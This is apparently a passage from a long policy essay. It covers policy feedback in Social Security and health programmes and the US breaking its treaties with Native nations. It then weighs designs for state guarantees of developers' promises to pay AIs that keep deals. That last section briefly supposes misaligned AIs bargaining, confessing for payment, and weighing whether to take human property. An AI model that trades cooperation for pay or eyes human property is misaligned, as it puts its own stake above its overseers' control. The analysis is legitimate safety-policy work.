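In the summer of 1941 Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, told Franklin Roosevelt that funding Social Security with payroll taxes had been a mistake. Roosevelt conceded the economic argument but said the taxes were "politics all the way through". He said they gave workers a right to their pensions, and that with the taxes in place "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". The Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum re: Famous FDR Quote* reproduces Gulick's record of the conversation.

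Roosevelt thought the right was legal as well as moral and political. Nestor's case later showed he was wrong about the law, but he seems to have been right about the politics. Most people think of Social Security as insurance they have paid for, although their taxes mainly fund the benefits of current retirees.

A policy can change later politics, for example by creating beneficiaries who defend it. Political scientists call this policy feedback. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) argues that policies do this in two ways, by giving people resources and incentives and by giving them information that shapes how they see their interests. *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell 2012) describes both effects in Social Security. Pensions gave older Americans money and free time, tied their welfare visibly to the government, and gave parties and interest groups an obvious set of people to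 recruit.

People also make plans around a promise. A worker who expects a pension saves less, and if a later government breaks the promise, she can't get back the years in which she might have saved more.

### Reagan and Thatcher

Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both wanted to shrink the welfare state but cut much less than they sought. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson argues that this was because cutting a benefit is a different political task from creating one. The people who will lose know roughly how much they will lose, while each taxpayer gains only a little.

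In May 1981 Reagan proposed cutting the pensions of people who retired at 62 from 80 percent of the full amount to 55 percent, starting the following January. The Senate, which his party controlled, voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against such a sudden cut.

Fewer politicians and institutions could block Thatcher, since a British prime minister with a majority in the Commons can pass most laws. In 1985 her government proposed abolishing the State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme, which supplemented the basic state pension. The government dropped the proposal after employers and pension companies objected. But in 1986 Parliament cut the scheme's future benefits heavily and gave people a financial incentive to leave it for private pensions. The scheme was only eight years old, so few people depended on it yet.

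Social Security was much harder to replace because it was older. A worker who earns $50,000 and her employer together pay $6,200 in payroll tax. If she puts that money into a private account instead, somebody still has to provide $6,200 for today's retirees. Pierson calls this the double payment problem. The problem would protect Social Security to some extent even if retirees never voted.

Thatcher did better in housing, where she offered people something in return. Her government let tenants buy their council homes at a discount, and more than a million did. The buyers then had good reason to oppose anyone who wanted to reverse the policy.

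### Older Americans in politics

*Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell, 2002) compared Americans aged 65 and over with younger adults. In a 1981 survey, 81 percent of the older group followed news about Social Security closely, compared with 54 percent of the younger group. In 1996, 12 percent of older people gave money to a campaign, compared with 9 percent of those aged 35 to 64 and 3 percent of those under 35. Older people were also the most likely to vote, although they had the lowest incomes and the least schooling of any age group.

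Age brings many changes besides a pension, so Campbell's comparison between richer and poorer retirees is more informative. Richer people usually participate more in politics. The poorest two-fifths of older Americans, however, got more than 80 percent of their income from Social Security, while the richest fifth got only 18 percent. If depending on the programme makes people politically active, poorer retirees should be more active than richer ones on Social Security.

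Campbell found that the richer retirees were, the less likely they were to have complained to an official about Social Security payments. Voting and donating with Social Security in mind rose with income at first and then fell.

The evidence on complaints is thin. It comes from 235 people, and Campbell's estimates of the chance of complaining are never much above 5 percent, so the pattern is probably based on a dozen or so people who complained. Some of them may have been reporting a mistake in their own cheque rather than defending the programme.

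Researchers also struggle to separate a programme's effects from its recipients' characteristics because they can't assign pensions at random. In a 2012 review, Campbell warns that retirees and welfare recipients differ so much that statistical controls may not make them comparable.

Changes over time offer a little evidence that benefits lead recipients to become politically active. In the 1950s, when Social Security paid modest benefits to only some of the elderly, older people took part in politics less than younger ones, according to *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of Campbell's 2003 book. But much else changed in the following decades, including the introduction of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. And *Bringing the Constituents Back In*, a study of letters to Congress in the 1950s, finds that the expansion of Social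 Security partly resulted from constituents' demands and partly created new ones.

Old-Age Assistance, a programme for destitute older people that expanded rapidly after 1935, provides a better test of whether benefits increase turnout. States chose how much to pay and how many people to cover. Broadstreet's *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act* describes a study that compared turnout in counties with many older residents and counties with few, as states' policies diverged. The average rise in payments between presidential elections, about $84 a year for each recipient, increased turnout in the older counties by 0.93 percentage points. Covering more people had no clear effect on turnout.

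Many applicants to this programme found the caseworkers' scrutiny humiliating, so the result suggests that enough money can outweigh bad treatment. But the effect was small, and some of the extra voters may have been recipients' adult children. The study also measured only turnout, so it does not show that these voters protected the programme.

### Airlines and tax breaks

Businesses that have adapted to a promise can also become its defenders. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik asks why some reforms last after the politicians who passed them have moved on, while others erode.

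The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended federal control of fares and routes, against the wishes of most large airlines. New carriers entered the market, several old ones failed, and the survivors built hub networks that made sense only if they could choose their own routes. The agency that had regulated fares closed at the end of 1984. By then, returning to the old system would have required Congress to create a new regulator and airlines to abandon expensive investments.

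The Tax Reform Act of 1986 looked at least as secure. It cut the top income tax rate from 50 percent to 28 percent and made up the revenue by closing tax breaks. An early version passed the Senate 97 to 3. By 1993 Congress had raised the top rate to 39.6 percent, and it kept adding new tax breaks.

The 1986 Act left Congress's tax committees with their full power to grant tax breaks, and few businesses had made investments that depended on a simple tax code. Suppose a new break is worth $1 million a year to each of 1,000 companies. It costs $1 billion a year, or $10 for each of 100 million households. The companies will lobby for it, and few households will notice. Patashnik's comparison suggests that what people do after a reform passes matters more than how many legislators voted for it.

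### Two programmes that lost

In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which capped older patients' out-of-pocket costs. AARP, the largest organisation of older Americans, supported it, but older people persuaded Congress to repeal it in 1989.

They had to pay for the new coverage themselves, through higher premiums and a surtax on the richest 40 percent of them, which could reach $800 a person in the first year. Campbell points out that few patients ever faced catastrophic costs, and that many who paid the surtax already had private insurance against such costs. Congress repealed the law before most of its benefits had begun, so few people had come to rely on it.

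Congress designed the prescription drug benefit of 2003 very differently. More than 80 percent of older people took at least one prescription medicine, general taxes paid for most of the benefit, and patients did not have to wait for a fund to build up. The beneficiaries defended it. Older people were well organised in both cases, but in 1989 they used their influence against the earlier programme.

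Aid to Families with Dependent Children, by contrast, still lacked effective defenders after six decades. It paid cash to poor families, mostly single mothers and their children, from 1935 until 1996, when Congress replaced it with fixed grants to the states, work requirements and time limits. Benefits left families below the poverty line, and caseworkers seemed to have arbitrary control over them. Campbell reports that recipients took part in politics even less than would be expected from their low incomes. About two-thirds of recipients were children, who could not vote.

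Means-tested programmes don't always discourage people in this way. Campbell cites a study of food stamps, which help poor people buy groceries. It found that young adults who had grown up poor were more active in politics in states where food stamps reached more of those eligible. But the study had no data on which families received them.

### The Affordable Care Act

By 2017 millions of Americans had health insurance because of the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Republicans had promised for seven years to repeal it, and they now controlled Congress and the presidency. The House passed a repeal bill in May by 217 to 213. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026. Hospitals, doctors' groups and several Republican governors objected, and in July the Senate's last attempt failed by 49 to 51, with three Republicans voting against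 it.

This fits the theory, though one more vote in the Senate would have sent the bill back to the House or made it law. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a study that followed people's responses to the Act over time, also warns that partisanship and distrust of government can cancel the effect of benefits. People react to a policy's burdens too. In December 2017 Congress abolished the penalty for going without insurance, a part of the Act that had few defenders.

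In July 2025 Congress cut federal spending on Medicaid, the health programme for poor and disabled people, by roughly $900 billion over ten years. Medicaid covered about 70 million people, around as many as Social Security, yet the law passed the House by 218 votes to 214 and the Senate by the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Supporters presented much of the cut as a work requirement for adults who could work. States had until January 2027, two months after the next congressional elections, to introduce that requirement. People who lose coverage because they didn't file the right form may also blame the state office or themselves rather than Congress.

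The enhanced insurance subsidies are a harder case for the theory because they had many of the advantages that protect a programme. Congress introduced them in 2021 as a temporary addition to the Affordable Care Act's original subsidies and later extended them through 2025. Enrolment in the Act's insurance plans rose from about 12 million to more than 24 million over the period, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fewer Americans sign up for Affordable Care Act health insurance* (2026). About 22 million people received the enhanced subsidies. Talking Points Memo's *5 Points on the Impact of Congress Letting ACA Subsidies Expire* (2026) cites a poll in which 78 percent of adults, including 59 percent of Republicans, wanted the subsidies to continue.

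Democrats refused to fund the government unless Congress extended the ACA subsidies, which led to a 43-day shutdown, but the subsidies still expired. CBS News' *ACA enrollment sinks sharply as coverage costs soar in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate that recipients' average yearly premiums would rise from $888 to $1,904. The House passed a three-year extension in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate.

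The original subsidies survived (Luhby 2025, *The ACA’s enhanced subsidies have expired. Here’s what you need to know*). The enhanced subsidies needed a new law to continue, as full Social Security benefits will in 2032. In 2017, defenders of the Act needed to block a repeal bill in only one chamber, but in 2025 they needed both chambers and the president to approve an extension. Beneficiaries strong enough to stop a repeal can therefore still lose a benefit when it expires.

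Voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The health cuts were not the only issue, since the war in Iran and the general cost of living also counted heavily against Republicans, according to Hindustan Times' *Five takeaways from democrats’ stunning midterm blowout* (2026). Even a clear protest vote against the cuts would not restore the money by itself. Democrats had won at least 237 House seats and 54 Senate seats by the day after the election, CBS News' *Democrats' election rout is poised to dramatically reorder federal health policy* reported, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. In early December, The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) noted that none of the Democrats' plans to reverse the cuts could become law before the new Congress met on 3 January.

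### Which constituencies hold

Having many beneficiaries is not enough to protect a promise, as Medicaid shows. Each person's benefit must also be large enough to be worth defending. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives American workers up to 12 weeks off to recover from illness or care for relatives, but the leave is unpaid and few can afford to take it. Campbell reports that no constituency has formed to protect or expand it.

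People also have to know where the benefit comes from. Americans who get help with child care or college costs through tax credits often don't recognise it as a government benefit, so they have little reason to watch what Congress does with it. Beneficiaries also need to expect the benefit for long enough to gain from defending it. Retirees who campaign for better pensions may receive them for twenty years, but students will probably have graduated before a campaign for cheaper loans changes the law.

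Organisations turn these interests into pressure, but they can misjudge their members, as AARP did in 1988. Older Americans could correct the mistake because they were used to contacting Congress themselves. Poor families had fewer groups acting for them in 1996 and were much less able to act on their own.

Public sympathy matters because beneficiaries are usually a minority. Most people expect to grow old, so they can imagine needing a pension, but they rarely expect to need welfare and often underestimate the chance that they will. Sympathy is probably most important for people who can't vote. Children, for example, depend on adults to defend their benefits, and many of the adults closest to the children on welfare were poor and politically inactive.

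Beneficiaries also defend their own benefits more reliably than they defend the promise as a whole. The 1983 rise in the retirement age, for example, spared everyone close to retiring.

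## Treaties with Native American nations

Between 1778 and 1871, the United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native American nations, promising land, food, money and protection, usually in exchange for peace or territory. Like Ephram Nestor, the people who relied on these promises had hardly anyone in Congress to defend them. Congress did not make all Native Americans citizens until 1924, and Arizona kept those living on reservations from voting until 1948.

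Native American nations had no general right to sue over broken treaties. The 1863 law that gave the Court of Claims power to enter judgments also barred it from hearing claims under Indian treaties. To sue, a tribe first had to persuade Congress, which had often broken the treaty itself, to pass a special law allowing the case.

The United States stopped making treaties with Native American nations in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented having to fund promises it had no say in. The president needed only the Senate's consent to make a treaty. A clause in that year's spending law barred the United States from recognising any tribe as a nation with which it could make a treaty, but existing treaties stayed in force. Officials kept negotiating with tribes, but both houses then had to pass the resulting agreements as ordinary laws.

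### Three-quarters of the men

Under the Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867, with the Kiowa and Comanche, and the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, with the Sioux, a later treaty giving up shared reservation land would be valid only if at least three-quarters of the adult Native men signed it.

In 1892 federal commissioners got 456 Kiowa, Comanche and Apache men to sign away most of their reservation, in what is now Oklahoma, though whether that was enough signatures depended on how the eligible men were counted. Families would keep individual plots, and the government would pay $2 million, or 93 cents an acre, for the remaining land, about 2.15 million acres used for farming and grazing.

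| Count of adult men | Number | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Indian agent's certificate, 1892 | 562 | 81% |
| Payment roll of 1893, aged 21 and over | 639 | 71% |
| Payment roll of 1893, aged 18 and over | 725 | 63% |

The Indian agent, the federal official in charge of the reservation, would have received land under the agreement. The tribes also complained that interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre. In 1899, a council of 571 men asked Congress not to proceed.

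Although Congress had the lower percentages, it enacted the agreement in June 1900, in a section of a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. Congress dropped the agent's land and added 480,000 acres of shared grazing land, but did not ask the tribes to approve the changes. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued to stop the law. The president opened the land to settlers in August 1901, while the case was on appeal.

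### Perfect good faith

Lone Wolf argued that the treaty had given the tribes a property right that the Fifth Amendment protected and that Congress could end only with the consent of three-quarters of their men. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected his claim and held that Congress could abrogate an Indian treaty by passing a law that conflicted with it.

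That much was ordinary American law, since Congress can also override a treaty with a foreign country. But the Court added that Congress had always held plenary, or broad, power over the tribes, and that this power was political and beyond the control of judges. It therefore refused to consider whether the commissioners had obtained the signatures by fraud or had collected too few. It presumed that Congress had acted "in perfect good faith" and told the tribes to take any complaint to Congress.

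The Court described the tribes as wards of the government and the sale as "a mere change in the form of investment". A guardian may sell a child's land and hold the money for the child, so on this view Congress was managing the tribes' property rather than breaking a promise. The $2 million payment gave the comparison some support. But a court can normally check whether a guardian got a fair price, and here the government was selling land that its own citizens wanted.

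### The Black Hills

The Sioux had made their treaty from a stronger position, after a war against American forts and roads in their territory. The historian Doane Robinson later called the treaty the only case in which the United States had fought a war and then conceded everything its enemy demanded. The government set apart about half of what is now South Dakota as a reservation and agreed to keep unauthorised people out.

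In 1874 an Army expedition under George Custer confirmed there was gold in the Black Hills, which lay inside the reservation. At first, soldiers turned prospectors back. In 1875 the government offered $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year in rent, but Sioux leaders would not sell for less than $70 million. That November President Grant secretly decided the Army would stop resisting the miners.

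War followed in 1876. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn, but the Army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, which left them dependent on government food. The treaty's promise of rations had expired in 1872, and in August 1876 Congress refused to pay for more unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. A commission then got signatures from chiefs and leading men, who made up about 10 percent of the adult Sioux men. Congress enacted this "agreement" on 28 February 1877 and took more than seven million acres.

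### A century in court

The Sioux needed Congress's help three times to get a ruling on whether the government owed them for the land. A 1920 law let them sue, and they filed their claim in 1923. In 1942 the Court of Claims dismissed it as a moral claim, which the 1920 law did not allow the court to decide.

In 1946 Congress created the Indian Claims Commission, the first general forum for tribes' old grievances against the government. It could award money but not return land. The Sioux lost there in 1954 after their lawyer presented an inadequate record. They persuaded the courts to reopen the case, and the commission ruled for them in 1974. But the next year the Court of Claims held that its 1942 decision barred their constitutional claim, though it called the affair a "ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings". Congress lifted that bar in 1978.

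The remaining dispute was mostly about interest. The government already had to pay about $17.5 million for its dishonourable dealings, but the Sioux could collect interest only if they proved that it had taken their property under the Fifth Amendment. The Court of Claims decided this by asking whether Congress had made an honest effort in 1877 to give them the full value of their land. If so, Congress had acted as a guardian and the government owed nothing more.

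In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court approved this test and ruled for the Sioux, eight to one. The government had spent at least $43 million on rations for the Sioux, but nobody in Congress had treated the food as payment for the Black Hills. The majority also said that the presumption of good faith from *Lone Wolf* had "little to commend it" in such cases, and that judges must examine the historical record. Justice Rehnquist dissented because he thought Congress had no power to reopen a case the courts had finally decided.

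In *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979), the U.S. Court of Claims allowed simple interest of 5 percent a year on $17,103,484, the 1877 value of the land and some rights of way. The interest came to $855,174 a year, or about $88.4 million by July 1980. The court allowed another $450,000 for gold that miners had removed before the seizure, but without interest because it did not consider the removal a taking by the government. The total was about $106 million. If the interest had compounded yearly, the award for the land and rights of way alone would have been about $2.7 billion.

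### Why the Sioux refuse the money

The Sioux tribes have never accepted the award. They say the land was never for sale, and PBS (2011) reported that they consider taking the money the same as selling it. Mario Gonzalez, a lawyer for the Oglala Sioux, has said that accepting payment could forfeit their claim to the hills, according to SDPB (2022). They have refused despite severe poverty. PBS's *Why the Sioux are refusing $1.3 billion* reported that half the children were poor in the county that includes much of the Pine Ridge Reservation.

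Some members disagree, and 19 people from eight Sioux tribes sued in 2009 to have the money distributed. *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed* (Red Lodge, 2011) reported that they lost.

The Interior Department holds and invests the money, and nobody outside the government and the tribes knows exactly how much there is. SDPB put the total at $2 billion in 2022, and a year later The Christian Science Monitor's *When $1 billion isn't enough* put it at more than $1 billion. Some totals may include a separate award of about $40 million for land east of the hills. *Black Hills still not for sale* (Nauman, 2025) treats the figure of more than $1 billion as speculation. When CNN requested the balance, the Oglala Sioux asked the department to keep it secret, partly because publishing it would help people press the tribes to pay it out.

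The award was still unclaimed in May 2026, according to Colorado Politics' *Tribes sue to halt exploratory drilling in Black Hills* (2026). That spring, nine tribes sued the Forest Service for letting a company drill for graphite near Pe'Sla, a ceremonial meadow in the Black Hills. Sioux tribes own parts of the meadow only because they bought the land between 2012 and 2018, as CBS News' *9 tribes sue to stop exploratory drilling in Black Hills* explains. The Economic Hardship Reporting Project's *A rare win in Indian Country* (2026) reports that the tribes drove the company out.

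### Clear evidence

The *Sioux Nation* ruling made Congress pay for breaking a treaty, and other rulings made it harder for Congress to break one by accident. American courts have long said that they read Indian treaties as the Native signatories would have understood them, and resolve doubts in their favour. This resembles the ordinary rule of reading an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, because government negotiators wrote the treaties in English and often relied on poor interpreters.

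Courts began to apply similar caution to later statutes. In 1954 Congress ended federal supervision of the Menominee in Wisconsin, and the state concluded that their treaty rights to hunt and fish had ended too. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1968, refusing to assume that Congress had taken away a property right without saying so and exposed the government to a claim for compensation.

In *United States v. Dion* (1986) the justices required clear evidence that Congress had considered the conflict with a treaty and chosen to override the treaty. They found that evidence in a ban on hunting eagles. Because Congress had provided for permits for Native religious use, they reasoned, it must have understood that the ban restricted Native hunters. Congress can therefore still override a treaty under this test, as long as it does so deliberately and not through neglect.

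### Half the salmon

In treaties of 1854 and 1855, tribes in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" the settlers. By the 1960s, non-Native boats were catching most of the salmon before the fish reached those places, and the state was arresting Native people who fished there.

The federal government sued Washington State on the tribes' behalf in 1970. Four years later, Judge George Boldt ruled that the treaties entitled them to up to half of the fish that could safely be caught. Many non-Native fishers ignored the ruling, and the state's highest court held that state fisheries officials had no power to carry it out. Boldt then supervised much of the fishery, with help from federal agencies. The Supreme Court largely upheld his ruling in 1979, though it said the tribes' share could fall below half if they needed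 less for a moderate living.

The tribes got the fish themselves, whereas the Sioux got only an offer of money. The tribes were fortunate that the party resisting the federal promise was Washington State. The federal government could enforce the promise without bearing the loss itself, and a state has no immunity when the United States sues it.

### McGirt and its limits

Oklahoma convicted Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, of sexually abusing a child. He argued that only the federal government could prosecute him, because the crime took place on the reservation that the United States had promised the Creek Nation after forcing it west in the 1830s. Congress had since divided the reservation into private plots and made Oklahoma a state. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the reservation still existed, because no statute had clearly ended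 it.

The Creek reservation covers about three million acres, including most of Tulsa. Oklahoma's courts soon recognised several other reservations on the same reasoning. The ruling mainly changed who could prosecute crimes involving Native people and did not transfer anyone's house or farm, which probably made it easier for five justices to accept. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, acknowledged that Congress could still end the reservation if it said so clearly.

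Justice Ginsburg, one of the five, died two months later. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022) her successor, Justice Barrett, joined the four *McGirt* dissenters to hold that states may prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. The ruling left the reservations in place but gave Oklahoma back some of the power it had lost. Gorsuch, now dissenting, pointed to an 1835 treaty promising the Cherokee that no state would have jurisdiction over their land without their consent.

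The Navajo's 1868 treaty promised them a permanent home in a dry region, and courts have long held that such a promise implies a right to enough water. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Navajo wanted the government to assess how much water they needed and plan how to secure it. Five justices held that the treaty did not require this because it listed specific duties, such as supplying seeds and farm tools, and finding water was not among them. In dissent, Justice Gorsuch wrote that the Navajo were mainly asking the government to identify the water rights it controls for them as trustee.

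### What conquest added

Governments have broken other promises for some of the same reasons. By 1874 the United States already had what it wanted from the Fort Laramie Treaty, including peace and freedom to build railways outside the reservation, and the discovery of gold made the promise much more expensive to keep. Congress could override the treaty by passing a law, and sovereign immunity kept the Sioux out of court for decades. American holders of gold bonds faced all three problems in the 1930s.

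The bondholders had other protections, however. They could sell their bonds or refuse to lend again, and the government expected to need their money. The Sioux depended on the government for food and could not take their land elsewhere. The Fort Laramie Treaty reflected the balance of power in 1868, and once that balance changed, the government had little to fear from breaking the treaty.

The courts also treated Native claims differently because of race. In *Lynch* the Supreme Court held that Congress could not cancel soldiers' insurance just to save money. Three decades earlier it had refused to consider whether Congress had dealt honestly with the Kiowa, and quoted an older opinion that trusted the United States to behave as "a Christian people" would toward "an ignorant and dependent race". Because the Court believed Native people needed a guardian, it let Congress make promises to them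 and then decide what was good for them.

That belief has weakened, but it influenced the law. In 1955 the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for taking land where Native people had always lived, unless Congress had recognised their ownership. A treaty had recognised the Sioux's ownership of their land, so the courts awarded them about $106 million after the government broke it.

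Demand for land is probably the main reason the government wanted to break its promises, and racial doctrine explains why so few institutions stopped it. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, the government divided tribal land into individual parcels of 40 to 160 acres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Management of Tribal Trust Funds*. It sold much of the remaining land to settlers. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

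Settlement of the land also made the breaches hard to reverse. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that the Oneida Nation could not avoid local property taxes on land it had bought back in New York, even though the state had acquired the land unlawfully. The majority relied partly on how many other people had settled there and how long the Oneida had waited to bring their claim, although for much of that time no court would have heard it.

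## Designing a state guarantee for promises to AI

People designing a guarantee for AIs could choose its form in advance, whereas Native American nations usually had to accept whatever form of promise the United States offered. Suppose again that a developer agrees in 2028 to pay a trustee $100 million in 2040 if an AI keeps its side of a deal. A state could back that promise with an official declaration or a statutory guarantee. It could instead protect money that an independent trustee already holds, give AIs legal rights to trade, or share a guarantee with other states.

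The table gives a rough judgement of each design at the five steps between promise and payment. It assumes careful drafting and a legal system like that of the United States.

| Design | Authority | Access to court | Remedy | Release of money | Later change of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official declaration | Weak | None | None | None | A new president can drop it |
| Statutory guarantee | Strong | Strong until repeal | Strong for a fixed sum | Strong until repeal | Weak |
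| Assets held by a trustee | Strong if the donor owns them | Needed only if someone interferes | Needed only if someone interferes | Already done | Moderate |
| Rights to trade | Strong | Strong against companies | Usually damages | Mostly private money | Weak at first |
| Guarantee shared by several states | Needed in each state | Depends on the court | Strong if each owes the whole sum | A separate decision in each state | Moderate |

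### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and assign a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026).

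The companies made these promises, the state guaranteed nothing, and none of the promises concerns paying AIs. Even if the page had included a sentence guaranteeing developers' payments to AIs, Trump's signature alone would not have authorised anyone to spend $100 million in 2040. A trustee would have had no valid contract to sue on and no appropriation to collect from, and a later president could have ignored the sentence without repealing anything. Like the Idaho wheat farmers in *Merrill*, the trustee would have relied on an assurance from an official who had no authority to give it, and would have had less excuse than the farmers for not checking.

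A declaration can still influence what people do. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, but only "aim to" have board committees review their compliance by then. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

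Turning such commitments into law can take a long time. The Accord says only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The Biden administration obtained similar voluntary commitments in 2023, and Crowell & Moring noted three years later that Congress was still considering a bill with many of the same principles. Existing law gives officials more power. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

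An AI could probably confirm that a declaration existed, since newspapers around the world would report it. The AI would then need reason to think that officials would pay voluntarily, such as their record of making smaller payments.

### A statute with money behind it

Congress could authorise an agency to guarantee developers' payments to trustees. Congress could also waive the government's immunity in a named court and appropriate in advance whatever the guarantees cost. The statute could fix the sum and the interest on late payment, and make the government liable if a change in the law stopped the developer from paying.

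Someone also has to decide whether the AI kept its side of the deal. If the guaranteeing agency decides, it can avoid paying without repudiating the guarantee, by finding that the AI withheld something. An independent panel would be safer, provided its members didn't depend on the agency for their jobs or budget.

The remaining weakness is repeal. Even if *Lynch* protected the debt itself, Congress could still withdraw the waiver or the appropriation.

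Before relying on the guarantee, an AI would need to verify that the statute was in force, that it covered the deal, and that the agency had signed. An old copy of the statute would not be enough. A developer could make an offer in 2030 citing a real 2028 law that Congress had since repealed, and an AI whose training data ended in 2029 would recognise the law but might not know about the repeal.

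### How much the guarantee adds

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose the developer will pay with probability 0.6. If it doesn't, the trustee turns to the state. The official had authority with probability 0.95, a court hears the case with probability 0.8, and it finds the state liable and gives an adequate remedy with probability 0.8. Officials release the money with probability 0.9, and the legislature leaves the promise alone with probability 0.5. Each figure assumes that the claim has passed the earlier steps, so the state pays with probability

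0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.27

The state's promise matters only in the 40 percent of cases where the developer fails to pay. The AI's chance of being paid is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.27, or about 0.71.

This calculation assumes that the developer's failure to pay is unrelated to the state's willingness to pay, which is reasonable if the developer has gone bankrupt. But if developers mostly fail to pay because the state has forbidden it, the state is unlikely to pay either, since a legislature that forbids a company to pay a misaligned AI probably won't pay the AI with taxpayers' money. The state's chance of paying after the developer fails might then be only 0.05, which would make the AI's total chance of being paid 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62.

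| | Chance of payment | Promise needed to match a certain 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 0.60 | 167 |
| Guarantee, developer fails for its own reasons | 0.71 | 141 |
| Guarantee, state usually forbids payment | 0.62 | 161 |

The last column assumes that the AI values money in proportion to its amount. With the guarantee, the developer can promise 26 less for the same effect in the better case and about 5 less in the worse case.

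With these inputs, making the promise harder to repeal matters more than better legal drafting. If the chance that the legislature leaves the promise alone rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the total rises to about 0.78. Making the official's authority certain adds less than one percentage point.

### The case for and against

The best reason for a guarantee is that the developer may be bankrupt by 2040. A government that expects to pay if the developer defaults also has a reason to supervise it. The government could charge the developer a fee for the guarantee, require it to set money aside, and recover from it anything the state pays.

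A guarantee may also discourage the state from forbidding the developer to pay, because the state would then owe the $100 million itself. This works only if the legislature doesn't cancel the guarantee in the same bill, and a majority angry enough to forbid the payment would probably cancel the guarantee too.

A guarantee could leave the AI worse off by weakening the developer's sense of obligation. Managers facing unhappy shareholders in 2040 might tell themselves that the AI will be paid anyway, while officials insist that the company should pay first. With the invented figures, the guarantee has no net benefit if it lowers the developer's chance of paying from 0.60 to about 0.45. If the state usually forbids payment, a fall to about 0.58 is enough.

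The state could limit this problem by guaranteeing payment only when the developer is insolvent. A solvent developer then couldn't shift responsibility to anyone else, and the trustee could sue it in an ordinary court. The narrower guarantee sacrifices little protection, because it still covers bankruptcy, where state support is most likely to help. It wouldn't protect the AI from a law forbidding payment, but a broader guarantee probably wouldn't either.

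### Money already in a trustee's hands

If the developer gave the trustee $55.7 million in 2028 and the money earned 5 percent a year, it would reach $100 million by 2040. The developer would lose the use of the money in the meantime, but the AI would no longer depend on the developer's finances or on a court ordering anyone to pay.

If a trust holds the money, the state needs to promise much less. It could exempt the trust from special taxes, agree not to seize it, and accept liability for compensation if it does. This promise addresses interference by the state, which a payment guarantee handles badly. To keep it, the legislature would only have to leave money alone, which is usually easier than finding money for an unpopular claimant.

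The choice of custodian matters, as the freezing of the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund's accounts showed. An independent trustee should take no instructions from the state or the developer, and could keep some assets in another country. Even then, a government can pressure owners without formally seizing their property, as Hungary did with private pension savers.

An AI would need to see who can give the trustee instructions, whether anyone else has a claim on the assets, and when the trustee must release them. A bank statement alone proves little because it is easy to forge.

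### Rights to trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which cover harms other than breach of contract. Corporations already have all three. The rights depend on one another, since an AI that could enforce a contract but not own anything could not keep its payment. Without the right to bring tort claims, an AI would have no remedy against a stranger who stole or damaged its property.

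Under this design the AI's debtors are mostly private companies, so sovereign immunity and appropriations rarely matter. The AI can also limit its exposure by collecting payment often. If it does $1 million of work a month for a customer and collects monthly, it loses about $1 million if the customer defaults. It can test the arrangement with small trades and see whether courts enforce contracts for other AIs. These protections don't help with a single confession, which the AI can sell only once.

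An AI that trades for years may also accumulate savings, and the state could take them all at once. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi mostly argues that AIs would be unwise to take human property, because once expropriation becomes normal, every owner fears being next. People then stop working and investing, and even those who took the property have little left to buy. The same reasoning might deter a state from taking AIs' savings, though this extends Assadi's argument.

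Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and would easily win a civil war. He accepts that the other states also care about Alaskans, but thinks they hold back mainly because taking everything would destroy confidence in property everywhere. He cites the economic collapse that followed when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. Unlike the argument based on trade, this one doesn't require the two sides to need each other's labour.

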